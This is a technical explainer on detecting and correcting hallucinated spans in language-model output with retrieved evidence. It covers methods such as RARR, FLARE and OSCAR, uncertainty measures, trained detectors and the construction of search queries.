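# Correcting flagged parts of generated text with retrieved evidence

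## What it means to correct part of a generated text

A language model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. One phrase in the sentence is wrong, and the rest of the answer may be fine. Methods for correcting part of a generated text try to find that phrase, look up evidence about it, and have the model write the phrase again while every other word stays as it was. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used this example to show how an error can mislead the very search that is supposed to correct it. The process has four steps:

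1. **Flag.** A detector marks "the University of Pennsylvania" as doubtful. The marked words are the flagged span, a span being any run of consecutive words or tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes).
2. **Search.** The system turns the flagged span into a query, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", and a search returns a short text, the passage.
3. **Regenerate.** The model writes the span again, this time with the passage in its input.
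4. **Put back.** The new words take the place of the old ones.

Each of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The detector may miss the university and mark Biden's name, the search may return a passage about someone else, or the model may have the right passage in its input and still write "Pennsylvania" again.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) describes them as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of expressing uncertainty, and argues that training and evaluation both reward guessing. Because the statements are plausible, a reader cannot identify them by their wording.

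The term "hallucination" also has an older meaning. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to any span that the source document does not support, even a true one. Later authors separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source but may be true. As models came to answer questions without a source document, the term widened again to include fluent but factually false statements.

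Whether a passage supports a statement is separate from whether the statement is true. Suppose the search about Biden returns a passage on his years in the Senate that mentions no university. The passage does not support "Biden attended the University of Delaware", although the statement is true. If the passage wrongly named the University of Pennsylvania instead, it would support a false statement. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a more common case, in which the question is who holds an office today and an old document names the previous holder. An answer that copies this name is faithful to the document but wrong.

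Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state which reference determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims (single checkable statements) is false according to that reference. A claim that the reference leaves open counts as unknown, not as a hallucination, so this definition of hallucination is narrower than the one used in summarization.

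A correction method can revise a statement so that a retrieved passage supports it, but whether the statement is then true depends on whether the passage is accurate. For this reason, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) avoid the term "fact-checking" for their system in *RARR*.

### Removing the error and keeping the rest

RARR takes a finished text, searches the web for evidence about it, and edits the parts that disagree with what it finds. Gao and colleagues judge the result on two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. Preservation starts from a human judgment of whether the edit kept the original intent (1 if it did so completely, otherwise 0), and multiplies this by

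1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the original),

with a floor of zero. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old text into the new one. Changing "Pennsylvania" to "Delaware" takes ten such edits, and the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania." has fifty characters, so a perfect correction scores 0.8. Inside an answer of a thousand characters the same correction would score 0.99.

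Neither attribution nor preservation is a useful measure alone. An editor that replaced the answer with a retrieved document would have perfect attribution, as Gao and colleagues point out, and an editor that changed nothing would have perfect preservation. Huang's review compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained for the task, using the same evidence and drafts for both. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and kept the original intent in 16.0% of cases, while RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points and kept the intent in 90.0%.

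Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of repairing a claim and found the same tension between removing unsupported content and keeping supported content. One of their examples is "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", where the source supports the sentence length but not the date. Deleting the claim loses both. Replacing it with a sentence from the source, or having a model rewrite it, keeps the fifteen years. Over 916 answers, deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%. According to one of the three models that judged the results, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39.2 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28.4. Another judge found reductions of only 4.3 and 1.5 points, so it is clearer that deletion removes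 more unsupported content than how much either method removes.

The amount of text a correction keeps is a poor guide to the quality of the result. In one reported case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, and the measure of retained text counted this as content that had been kept.

Correction can also damage text that was already right. The detector in that experiment had flagged 176 answers in which human annotators found nothing unsupported, and the repair stage edited 83.5% of them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 160 cases found 15 correct claims that the system had rewritten into errors after the verifier, the model that judges whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, wrongly judged them refuted.

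### How language models write, and how they fill a gap

Most language models write from left to right. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it, and picks one. The probability of a whole text of L tokens is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

When a left-to-right model reaches the name of the university, it can use only the words before it, "Joe Biden attended the University of". The sentence might continue "in the state he later represented in the Senate", which would identify the university, but the model has not generated those words yet. It can still correct the name afterwards if a prompt contains the full sentence and asks for a new version, but it normally rewrites the whole sentence, including the words that were right.

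In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced a random share of the tokens in each training text, anywhere from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model learned to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. LLaDA has no causal mask, the restriction in left-to-right models that hides later tokens from earlier positions, so each prediction draws on context on both sides.

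To write an answer, LLaDA starts from a response made up entirely of mask symbols. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, and masks the others again. In the variant called low-confidence remasking, the tokens it masks again are the ones to which it gave the lowest probability. With a response of 100 tokens and four equal steps, the model would predict 100 tokens and keep 25, then predict the remaining 75 and keep another 25, and so on until no masks remain. (In practice there are many more steps.)

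Correcting a span in a finished text also uses remasking. The system replaces "Pennsylvania" with mask symbols, and the model predicts those positions with the words on either side still visible. This is close to what the model did throughout its training. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Dream 7B* that their diffusion model fills gaps in a given text, and writes in orders other than left to right, without special training for either. They built Dream from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, so the two kinds of model are more alike than their procedures suggest. Context on both sides does not always help. If the sentence had gone on to mention Philadelphia, the visible words would make the model more likely to repeat the error.

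Diffusion models are still less common than left-to-right models and, so far, weaker. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes left-to-right models as dominant and the original LLaDA as behind strong ones such as Qwen2.5. It presents an improved successor to LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. Bie, Cao and colleagues had already scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025).

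### How a search finds a passage

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents, usually cut into passages. It scores each passage for relevance to a query and returns the passages in order of score. The two main ways to compute the score are word matching and embeddings.

Word matching scores a passage by the query words it contains. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight, adjusts for passage length, and adds less to the score each time a word is repeated. In the version given in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a word that occurs in ten of a million passages has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. In a query about Joe Biden's university, "Biden" therefore counts for far more than "which".

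An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Contriever, the retriever introduced in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021), computes one embedding for the query and one for each document. It scores each document by the dot product of the two embeddings, which is found by multiplying their numbers pairwise and adding the results. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a query and a document can then match in meaning with no words in common. For the query "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", an embedding search may rank "Biden took his degree at Delaware" highly even though the two share only a surname.

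Word matching can still outperform embeddings. The embedding model Contriever did beat BM25, which matches words, on 11 of 15 test collections, measured by how many of the relevant documents appeared in the first hundred results. But *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with a small embedding model on about 512,000 documents from a fictional company, and the answers based on BM25 scored 50.5 out of 100, against 29.9 for those based on embeddings. A larger embedding model might have narrowed the gap.

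### Two simpler alternatives

The usual way to give a model evidence is to search once, before it writes anything. The system uses the user's question as the query and puts the retrieved passages into the prompt, and the model then writes the whole answer. Jiang and colleagues consider this sufficient for short factual questions, where the question shows what information the model needs. Long answers are harder because the question may not show everything the model will need. For example, a search on Joe Biden's name before the model summarizes his life may return nothing about his education, and the system cannot detect that it needs a passage on the subject until the model has written a sentence about it.

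A model can still give an unsupported answer when its prompt includes retrieved passages. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which models added material from outside the retrieved documents, ignored the documents, or contradicted them. Retrieving documents before generating text therefore reduces the need for correction but does not remove it, and a system can retrieve first and also correct the output.

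The other alternative is to discard the answer and generate it again. This doesn't require a detector that can locate the error, and it can repair mistakes that such a detector would have missed. It also suits errors that have spread to later text. If the model followed "Pennsylvania" with a paragraph about student life in Philadelphia, changing the name in the first sentence would leave that paragraph wrong. But regenerating the answer puts every correct statement at risk again. In Huang's view, when an answer is right apart from one unsupported detail, revising only that detail preserves more of what was good in it. A second attempt without a retrieved passage also relies on the same model memory (what the model can state from its training alone) as the first. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which such attempts kept old errors or introduced new ones.

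Some methods fall between these options. FLARE, from Jiang and colleagues, drafts the next sentence. If any token in the draft has a low probability, it runs a search and writes the sentence again before moving on.

### OSCAR

OSCAR (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, April 2026) applies the whole process to diffusion models. It needs no additional training and runs on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, both small by current standards. The model first writes several versions of the same answer in parallel, eight by default, filling in the positions in a different random order each time. OSCAR then flags the spans where the versions disagree most, as measured by cross-chain entropy. Finally, it takes the version closest to the consensus, remasks the flagged spans, and has the model fill them again. When retrieval is in use, the model also gets a passage that Contriever finds in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.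 *OSCAR* reports tests on 500 examples from each of four datasets, although its detailed breakdown for one of them, RAGTruth, lists 1,788. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers. HotpotQA has multihop questions, which require a system to combine several facts. For example, answering "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a question from a similar dataset, requires first finding out who the founder was. CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice and serves as a control, since the parallel versions should nearly always agree on a one-token answer and leave nothing to correct. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions of data that models wrote from supplied sources, with human marks on the spans that the sources do not support. An error is therefore an unsupported statement in RAGTruth and a wrong answer in the other three datasets.

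## How uncertain spans are found

OSCAR flags the words that differ across several versions of an answer. Other systems use the probability the model gave each token, train a detector on labelled errors, or have a verifier compare every claim with evidence. These methods differ in the resources they need and the errors they miss.

### Token probability

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so token probability is the measure of uncertainty that requires the least extra computation. If the model gave "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.3 and divided the rest among other universities, the name is worth checking. FLARE uses token probabilities to decide when to search. Other methods use entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

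*The First Token Knows* (2026) describes a confidence score that needs only one generation. It takes the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes their entropy H:

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 100

The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The method needs access to the model's probabilities but doesn't need a second model.

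Relying on a model's probabilities can miss unsupported text and flag correct text. *HaluNet* (2025) points out that a model may give a high likelihood to an unsupported answer. The model's uncertainty may also be limited to a few tokens, so averaging over the whole answer can hide it. *CrossHallu* (2026) warns that uncertainty can reflect variety in wording and complex word forms. For example, a model that divides its probability between "attended" and "studied at" looks uncertain, although both are right.

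A diffusion model produces an entropy for every position at every step, but many of these values are of little use. *TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divided the positions at each step into those still masked, those already filled, and those being filled. The entropy of the tokens being filled best separated wrong answers from right ones, and late steps were more informative than early ones. The paper's score adds up this entropy, with more weight on later steps. It needs one generation and no training, but it rates the whole answer and does not locate the error.

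### Disagreement among repeated generations

A model can also answer the same question several times. If it names a different university each time, the name is probably a guess. This approach works without access to the model's probabilities, but every extra generation takes computing time.

Long answers rarely match word for word, so comparing them takes more than counting votes. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, split the original answer into claims. A second model then estimates the probability that a claim s follows from each of m other answers, y₁ to y_m, and the claim's score is the average:

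score(s) = [P(s follows from y₁) + … + P(s follows from y_m)] ÷ m

The claim that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania would score 0.5 if the probabilities for four other answers were 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, because the score is their average. The system flags every claim that scores below a chosen threshold. In tests, averaging did as well as or better than more complicated scoring methods, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

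Exact matching penalizes paraphrases too heavily. Semantic entropy, a common measure for short answers, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. No measure of disagreement can detect an error that the model repeats every time.

### Trained detectors

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a detector that reads a model's internal state as the model writes. For each token i it takes hᵢ, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes, and returns a score between 0 and 1:

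pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ keeps the result within range. The calculation adds almost no computation to generating the answer, and it gives a score for each token, which span correction needs.

Labelling the training texts accounts for most of the expense. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for the names, dates and citations in the texts and marked those it found no support for. To check the labels, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 80.6% of them but also wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so some of the detector's training labels were wrong.

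Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing scores 50 out of 100, and perfect separation scores 100. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the basic version of this detector scored 87, a version with additional trained weights scored 90, and semantic entropy scored 71.

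Two trained detectors for diffusion models track an answer's entropy over the steps of its generation. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to pick out the steps that best predict an error and another to classify the answer from those steps. Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that this approach lets uninformative tokens obscure the signal. Diffusion models generate text of a fixed length and fill unused positions with padding, so a short answer may consist mostly of tokens that carry no facts. Their detector, *DynHD*, removes the padding, then predicts how the entropy would develop if the answer were correct and measures how far the actual entropy departs from that prediction. In correct answers the entropy tended to fall steadily, while in wrong ones it levelled off or rose again near the end.

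On three question-answering datasets, TraceDet had an average AUROC of 72.0 on LLaDA and DynHD had 84.2. Neither needs repeated generations, which are slow in diffusion models because each one repeats all the steps. But both give a single score for the whole answer, so a high score would show that the answer about Biden is doubtful but not that the university is the problem.

Trained detectors also tend to do worse on texts unlike those in their training data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested several detectors on 6,461 examples from existing datasets with human-marked spans. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked words that are errors with the share of errors that the detector marked. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.323 on summaries from another dataset, FaithBench. RAGTruth's summaries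 contain few errors, and the detector still marked few words in FaithBench, where errors were more common.

### Checking claim by claim

A verifier checks the answer against evidence, regardless of how certain the model was. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks each sentence into small facts, each adding a little to the one before, and records which words each fact came from. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China", but the evidence mentions only China. The verifier accepts that enoki is a mushroom and that it is cultivated in China, but rejects the fact that adds "northern", so the system flags that word.

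This kind of checking requires evidence for every claim, including the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Checking takes less work when the evidence is already available, as in summarization. Otherwise the system has to search before it can flag anything, so flagging no longer saves searches.

Errors can occur at each stage. ENOKI cannot check a fact that it fails to extract. It also treats a fact as unsupported if the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts it, so it can flag true statements. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that claims passed when the evidence supported only some of their parts, and that the verifier sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence.

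Verifiers make mistakes even when they have the right passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one system gave the wrong result on 78 of 293 claims. When it had found the evidence, its most common error was to withhold a verdict on a claim that was clearly true or false. It also gave verdicts on claims that the evidence could not settle. It did this on 15 of the 26 such claims for which the collection contained sentences about a related claim, but on only 1 of the 39 for which the collection held nothing on the subject. A passage on a closely related subject can therefore be more misleading than no passage. In the cardiology audit, wrong verdicts of this kind led to correct claims being rewritten.

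### Cross-chain entropy

OSCAR generates eight versions of an answer, called chains, and measures how much they disagree at each position. Each chain fills its positions in a random order. Diffusion models normally fill their most confident positions first, and if every chain did this, an early "Philadelphia" could lead all eight to "Pennsylvania". Using random orders makes this less likely.

Shah and colleagues then take the final token at each position i in every chain. Let p̂ᵢ(v) be the share of chains with token v at that position. The cross-chain entropy is

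Hᵢ = −Σ p̂ᵢ(v) · log p̂ᵢ(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v that occur there. Suppose eight chains write about Biden's education. With logarithms to base 2, the results for three positions might be:

| Position | Tokens in the eight chains | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | "Biden" 8 times | 0 |
| Verb | "attended" 7 times, "entered" once | 0.54 |
| University | "Pennsylvania" 5 times, "Delaware" twice, "Scranton" once | 1.30 |

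For the university, the calculation is (5/8) · log₂(8/5) + (2/8) · log₂ 4 + (1/8) · log₂ 8 = 0.42 + 0.50 + 0.38 = 1.30. The maximum for eight chains is 3, reached when all of them differ. OSCAR can flag the university even though most chains give the wrong university, because the formula measures only how much the chains disagree.

Shah and colleagues interpret disagreement as factual uncertainty, but the verb "entered" only states the same fact in different words. The formula also compares tokens strictly by position. If one chain begins with "Joe Biden" and another with "Biden", every later word in the second chain comes one position earlier, so the formula counts disagreements even where the content is the same.

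OSCAR flags the positions whose entropy is above the 80th percentile for that answer, a level that Shah and colleagues chose after trying several others. In a 50-token answer, this means at most ten positions. Because the threshold is relative, OSCAR can flag ten tokens in a correct answer with varied wording, and it flags no more than ten even when 25 are wrong. If the chains agree at more than 80% of the positions, the threshold falls to zero and OSCAR flags only the positions with some disagreement.

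Neighbouring flagged positions become one span, which OSCAR extends by two tokens on either side. OSCAR also discards spans shorter than three tokens, but its description doesn't specify whether this happens before or after the extension. Discarding first would remove a wrong name that takes up a single token, while extending first would leave the minimum with almost no effect, since even a single token would become a five-token span.

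### How well OSCAR locates errors

To test the flags, Shah and colleagues ranked the positions in RAGTruth texts by entropy and counted how many hallucinated positions fell near the top. For LLaDA, the top 20% of OSCAR's ranking contained 67.3% of the hallucinated positions, compared with 47.8% for TraceDet's ranking and an expected 20% for a random choice. The top 10% contained 48.2% for OSCAR and 31.5% for TraceDet.

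The comparison with chance is more informative than the one with TraceDet, which Chang and colleagues designed to score whole answers. Shah and colleagues do not explain how they used TraceDet to rank positions. They also do not explain how they matched RAGTruth's labels, which annotators had attached to other models' text, to the text that LLaDA generated.

The 67.3% also doesn't measure how many correct tokens OSCAR flags. According to Huang and Lane, about 4% of the words in RAGTruth's answers to questions are unsupported. If LLaDA's text had the same rate, 40 of every 1,000 tokens would be unsupported. OSCAR would flag the top 20%, or 200 tokens, and regenerate all of them, including 27 of the 40 unsupported tokens and 173 correct ones.

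Results for telling wrong answers from right ones depend on the dataset and on how answers are graded. On the three question-answering datasets, OSCAR's average AUROC for LLaDA was 86.5 when GPT-4o judged correctness and 76.4 when answers had to match the reference exactly. DynHD's score of 84.2 is between the two, and Shah and colleagues say in one place that it is based on exact matching and in another that a model judged the answers. OSCAR's 86.5 also includes the effect of its correction stage. Cross-chain entropy alone scored 82.7, so the claim that it outperforms trained detectors holds against TraceDet but not clearly against DynHD.

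On RAGTruth the AUROC was 0.639 (63.9 on the same scale), which is not far above chance, probably because RAGTruth asks for longer texts. Eight chains can each word a summary differently without making a mistake, whereas their short answers to a trivia question either agree or differ.

### Confident errors

Some wrong answers show no disagreement, so a measure of uncertainty cannot catch them. Chang and colleagues describe a diffusion model that was asked to name the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790. The correct answer is New York, but the model had written "Philadelphia" by step 8 and still had it at steps 31 and 59 and in the final answer. A measure of uncertainty might catch the model's error about the lead actor in a television comedy, because its answer changed from "Hugh Mack" to "Tom F." to "Tom Hardy", all wrong.

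Shah and colleagues counted such confident errors for LLaDA:

| Dataset | Wrong answers | With zero disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 245 | 38 | 15.5% |
| HotpotQA | 315 | 63 | 20.0% |
| RAGTruth | 592 | 53 | 9.0% |

They describe these as counts of positions, but the totals match the number of wrong answers. For example, LLaDA got 49% of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, which is 245 questions.

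In their view, confident errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge and require retrieval, because remasking alone would reproduce them. But OSCAR searches only for spans it has flagged, so it retrieves no evidence for the errors where it would be most useful. If all eight chains write "Philadelphia", for example, the entropy is zero, so OSCAR never uses the name as a query and never retrieves the passage that could have supplied "New York".

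A model can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that models made between 9% and 43% of their errors with high certainty on questions they could answer correctly in other circumstances, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports similar cases, in which the wrong answer had a high probability and a low semantic entropy. Many correct answers also had low certainty, so lowering the threshold would flag more correct text and still miss the confident errors.

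Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how much harder these errors are to detect. They asked left-to-right models each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. As models grew from about one billion parameters to about 70 billion, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Every detector did worse on them. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

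| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 84.6 | 62.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 92.3 | 52.2 |
| Detector trained on internal states | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 94.8 | 84.7 |

Semantic entropy fell almost to chance, as expected of a measure that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Cross-chain entropy makes the same assumption. The second model helped because different models tend to make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A verifier with good evidence could also catch these errors, but it would have to check claims that nobody had reason to doubt.

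### Where an error begins and ends

Even when a detector finds the right error, it may mark the wrong words. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last two digits are wrong but an annotator may mark the whole phrase. For this reason, they adjusted their detector's training to reward it if at least one token in a wrong span received a high score.

People also disagree about where spans begin and end. Two annotators who independently marked 100 long answers for Rykov and colleagues agreed on about 80% of the characters. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most of the text is unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.580. The automatic labels in Rykov and colleagues' dataset had an F1 of 0.867 against the settled human labels for identifying incorrect sentences, and 0.569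 for identifying incorrect spans.

SHAM-Bench shows a similar gap between sentences and spans. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model prompted with instructions and the evidence, scored 0.691 on sentences and 0.498 on spans. The best detector for spans scored 0.518. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, so it often found the error but not its exact boundaries. Marks that were too long exceeded the human ones by 23 words on average, and those that were too short had 31 fewer words.

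Some of these failures may be due to errors in the human labels. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. No expert checked this classification, so the share is a rough estimate. Still, a low span score does not necessarily mean that a detector missed the error.

For regeneration, the exact boundary of the flagged span determines which words can change. If the span is too long, the model also rewrites correct words, and if it is too short, the words left in place can rule out the right answer. Suppose the text says that Biden took his law degree at "the University of Pennsylvania", when he took it at Syracuse University. If a detector flags only "Pennsylvania", even a model with the right passage can write only "the University of Syracuse". OSCAR extends the span by two tokens on either side.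 If each word is one token, the model could then replace "University of" as well and write "Syracuse University", but "the" would stay in front of it. The model could also change two words after the name that may have been correct.

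## Turning the flagged text into a search query

A flagged span shows what the system should look up, but is also the part of the answer most likely to be wrong. If the model has written that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for those words ranks passages about Pennsylvania higher. Leaving them out of the query may remove the only sign that the search is about a university. The user's request does not contain the error, but it may not mention Biden's education either.

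### Four kinds of query

A system can search with the flagged span alone, with the sentence after masking the doubtful words, with a question that the span would answer, or with the user's request joined to the draft. Word matching makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the collection holds three passages. One reports that Biden graduated from the University of Delaware, another covers the professorship he held at the University of Pennsylvania after his vice-presidency, and the last is a history of that university that never mentions him. Let "Biden" have a weight of 8, "Pennsylvania" 5 and "university" 2. Counting each query word once and ignoring all other words, the scores are:

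| Query | Delaware degree | Pennsylvania professorship | Pennsylvania history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span: "the University of Pennsylvania" | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Masked sentence: "Joe Biden attended" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Question: "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Request and draft: "Summarize Joe Biden's life. Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania." | 10 | 15 | 7 |

Only the bare span ranks the passage with the right answer last. It lacks Biden's name because a sentence usually names its subject outside the words in doubt. Masking can also produce a query without the name. If the sentence had begun with "He", the masked query would be "He attended", which matches almost anything. The boundaries of the flagged span also matter. Masking only "Pennsylvania" would leave "Joe Biden attended the University of", a better query than "Joe Biden attended".

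A generated question keeps the subject and specifies the missing information, but generating it takes an extra model call for each flagged span. The question can also repeat an error that the detector missed. If the draft said that Biden graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1966 and the detector flagged only the year, the question might be "When did Joe Biden graduate from the University of Pennsylvania?", which has no correct answer because he did not graduate from there.

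Joining the request to the draft keeps the search on Biden, but the passage about the professorship still ranks first. The passage about the Delaware degree ranks second, so a system that retrieves only one passage would miss it. An embedding search might do better with the generated question, because "attend" is closer in meaning to "graduated" than to "professorship".

### FLARE

Earlier systems had already searched with a hypothetical document written by a model. With FLARE, Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to long answers, one sentence at a time, and added a way to remove the doubtful words. They tested it on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, without any additional training. FLARE works as follows:

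1. It searches with the user's question and writes the first sentence with the retrieved passages in the prompt.
2. It drafts the next sentence without any passages.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, it accepts the sentence and moves on.
4. Otherwise it turns the draft into a query, replaces the old passages with the new ones, and writes the sentence again.

FLARE searches when a word's probability is below the threshold θ, and it leaves the word out of the query if the probability is also below a second threshold, β. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of multihop questions based on Wikipedia, θ was 0.8 and β was 0.4. With these settings, if "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.3, FLARE would search and leave the word out of the query. If the probability were 0.6, FLARE would still search but keep the word in the query.

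As an alternative to masking, FLARE can prompt a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to write a question answered by each span whose token probabilities fall below β. It runs a search for each question and merges the results into one ranked list.

Jiang and colleagues measured exact match, the percentage of final answers identical to the reference, on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. The model scored 28.2 without retrieval, 39.4 with a single search, and 51.0 with FLARE. Searching before every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query, scored 39.0, no better than a single search, probably because consecutive sentences in these answers are often about different people or things. The best alternative to FLARE scored 47.8 and used hand-written examples to make the model break each question into smaller ones.

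When the model was prompted to write its own search queries as it went along, it scored 42.4. It tended to write too few queries, and when it wrote too many, they disrupted the answer.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, FLARE scored 41.3, against 40.0 for a single search. On WikiAsp, where the model writes summaries from the open web, FLARE scored 53.4 for factual consistency, against 52.4. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", a single search lowered the score from 72.9 to 68.6, while FLARE raised it to 77.3. But FLARE's score fell when it searched for more than half of the sentences.

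FLARE did not significantly improve results on two other datasets. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dialogue dataset, average about 20 tokens, so they may not need several searches. In ELI5, which asks for in-depth answers to open-ended questions, a single search did not help significantly either. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to known difficulties in basing such answers on retrieved text and in grading them.

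### How much masking helped FLARE

Jiang and colleagues tested the query separately by varying the masking threshold on 2WikiMultihopQA. Searching with the whole draft sentence scored 48.8. Masking tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised the score to 49.8, while a threshold of 0.4 gave 51.0 and 0.6 gave 50.6. The best threshold, 0.4, gained 2.2 points over the whole sentence, or 11 of the 500 questions.

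Some of that gain may come from a difference in how often the two versions searched. The scores for using the whole sentence as the query are identical, on all four measures, to those of a version that searched before every sentence, whether or not the model was uncertain. If both sets of scores come from the same run, the whole-sentence and masked versions differed in how often they searched as well as in the query. The effect is probably small, since FLARE's results on this dataset levelled off once it searched for more than 60% of sentences.

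Generated questions did about as well as masking. With a hint added to each ASQA question, generated questions scored 46.2 and masking scored 45.7. On WikiAsp, both scored 53.4.

The content of the draft mattered more than the masking. Searching with the complete next sentence, even though it might contain an error, scored 48.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, almost ten points more than searching with the previous sentence.

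### Later tests of FLARE

FLARE did less well when other researchers ran it on smaller models. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, and Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, compared it with a single search based on the question. These are the exact-match scores on HotpotQA:

| Model | Tested by | Single search | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Su and colleagues | 16.4 | 14.9 |
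| Llama-2-13B | Su and colleagues | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | Su and colleagues | 25.4 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Min and colleagues | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Min and colleagues | 29.7 | 15.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Min and colleagues | 29.5 | 28.3 |

FLARE also fell below a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it had done best originally, with all six models.

Su and colleagues blame the timing of the searches rather than the query. Their system, DRAGIN, decides when to search by combining a token's entropy with its influence on later tokens, and ignores common function words. When they kept FLARE's query but used DRAGIN's trigger, the HotpotQA score rose from 18.0 to 26.2 for Llama-2-13B and from 9.2 to 22.5 for Vicuna-13B. Even with this trigger, FLARE's query did not beat searching only once.

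With the trigger held fixed, they compared five ways of building the query:

| Query | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Last 25 tokens | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| Full context | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| Previous sentence | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| Latest sentence without low-probability tokens (FLARE) | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Words chosen by attention (DRAGIN) | 31.4 | 28.8 |

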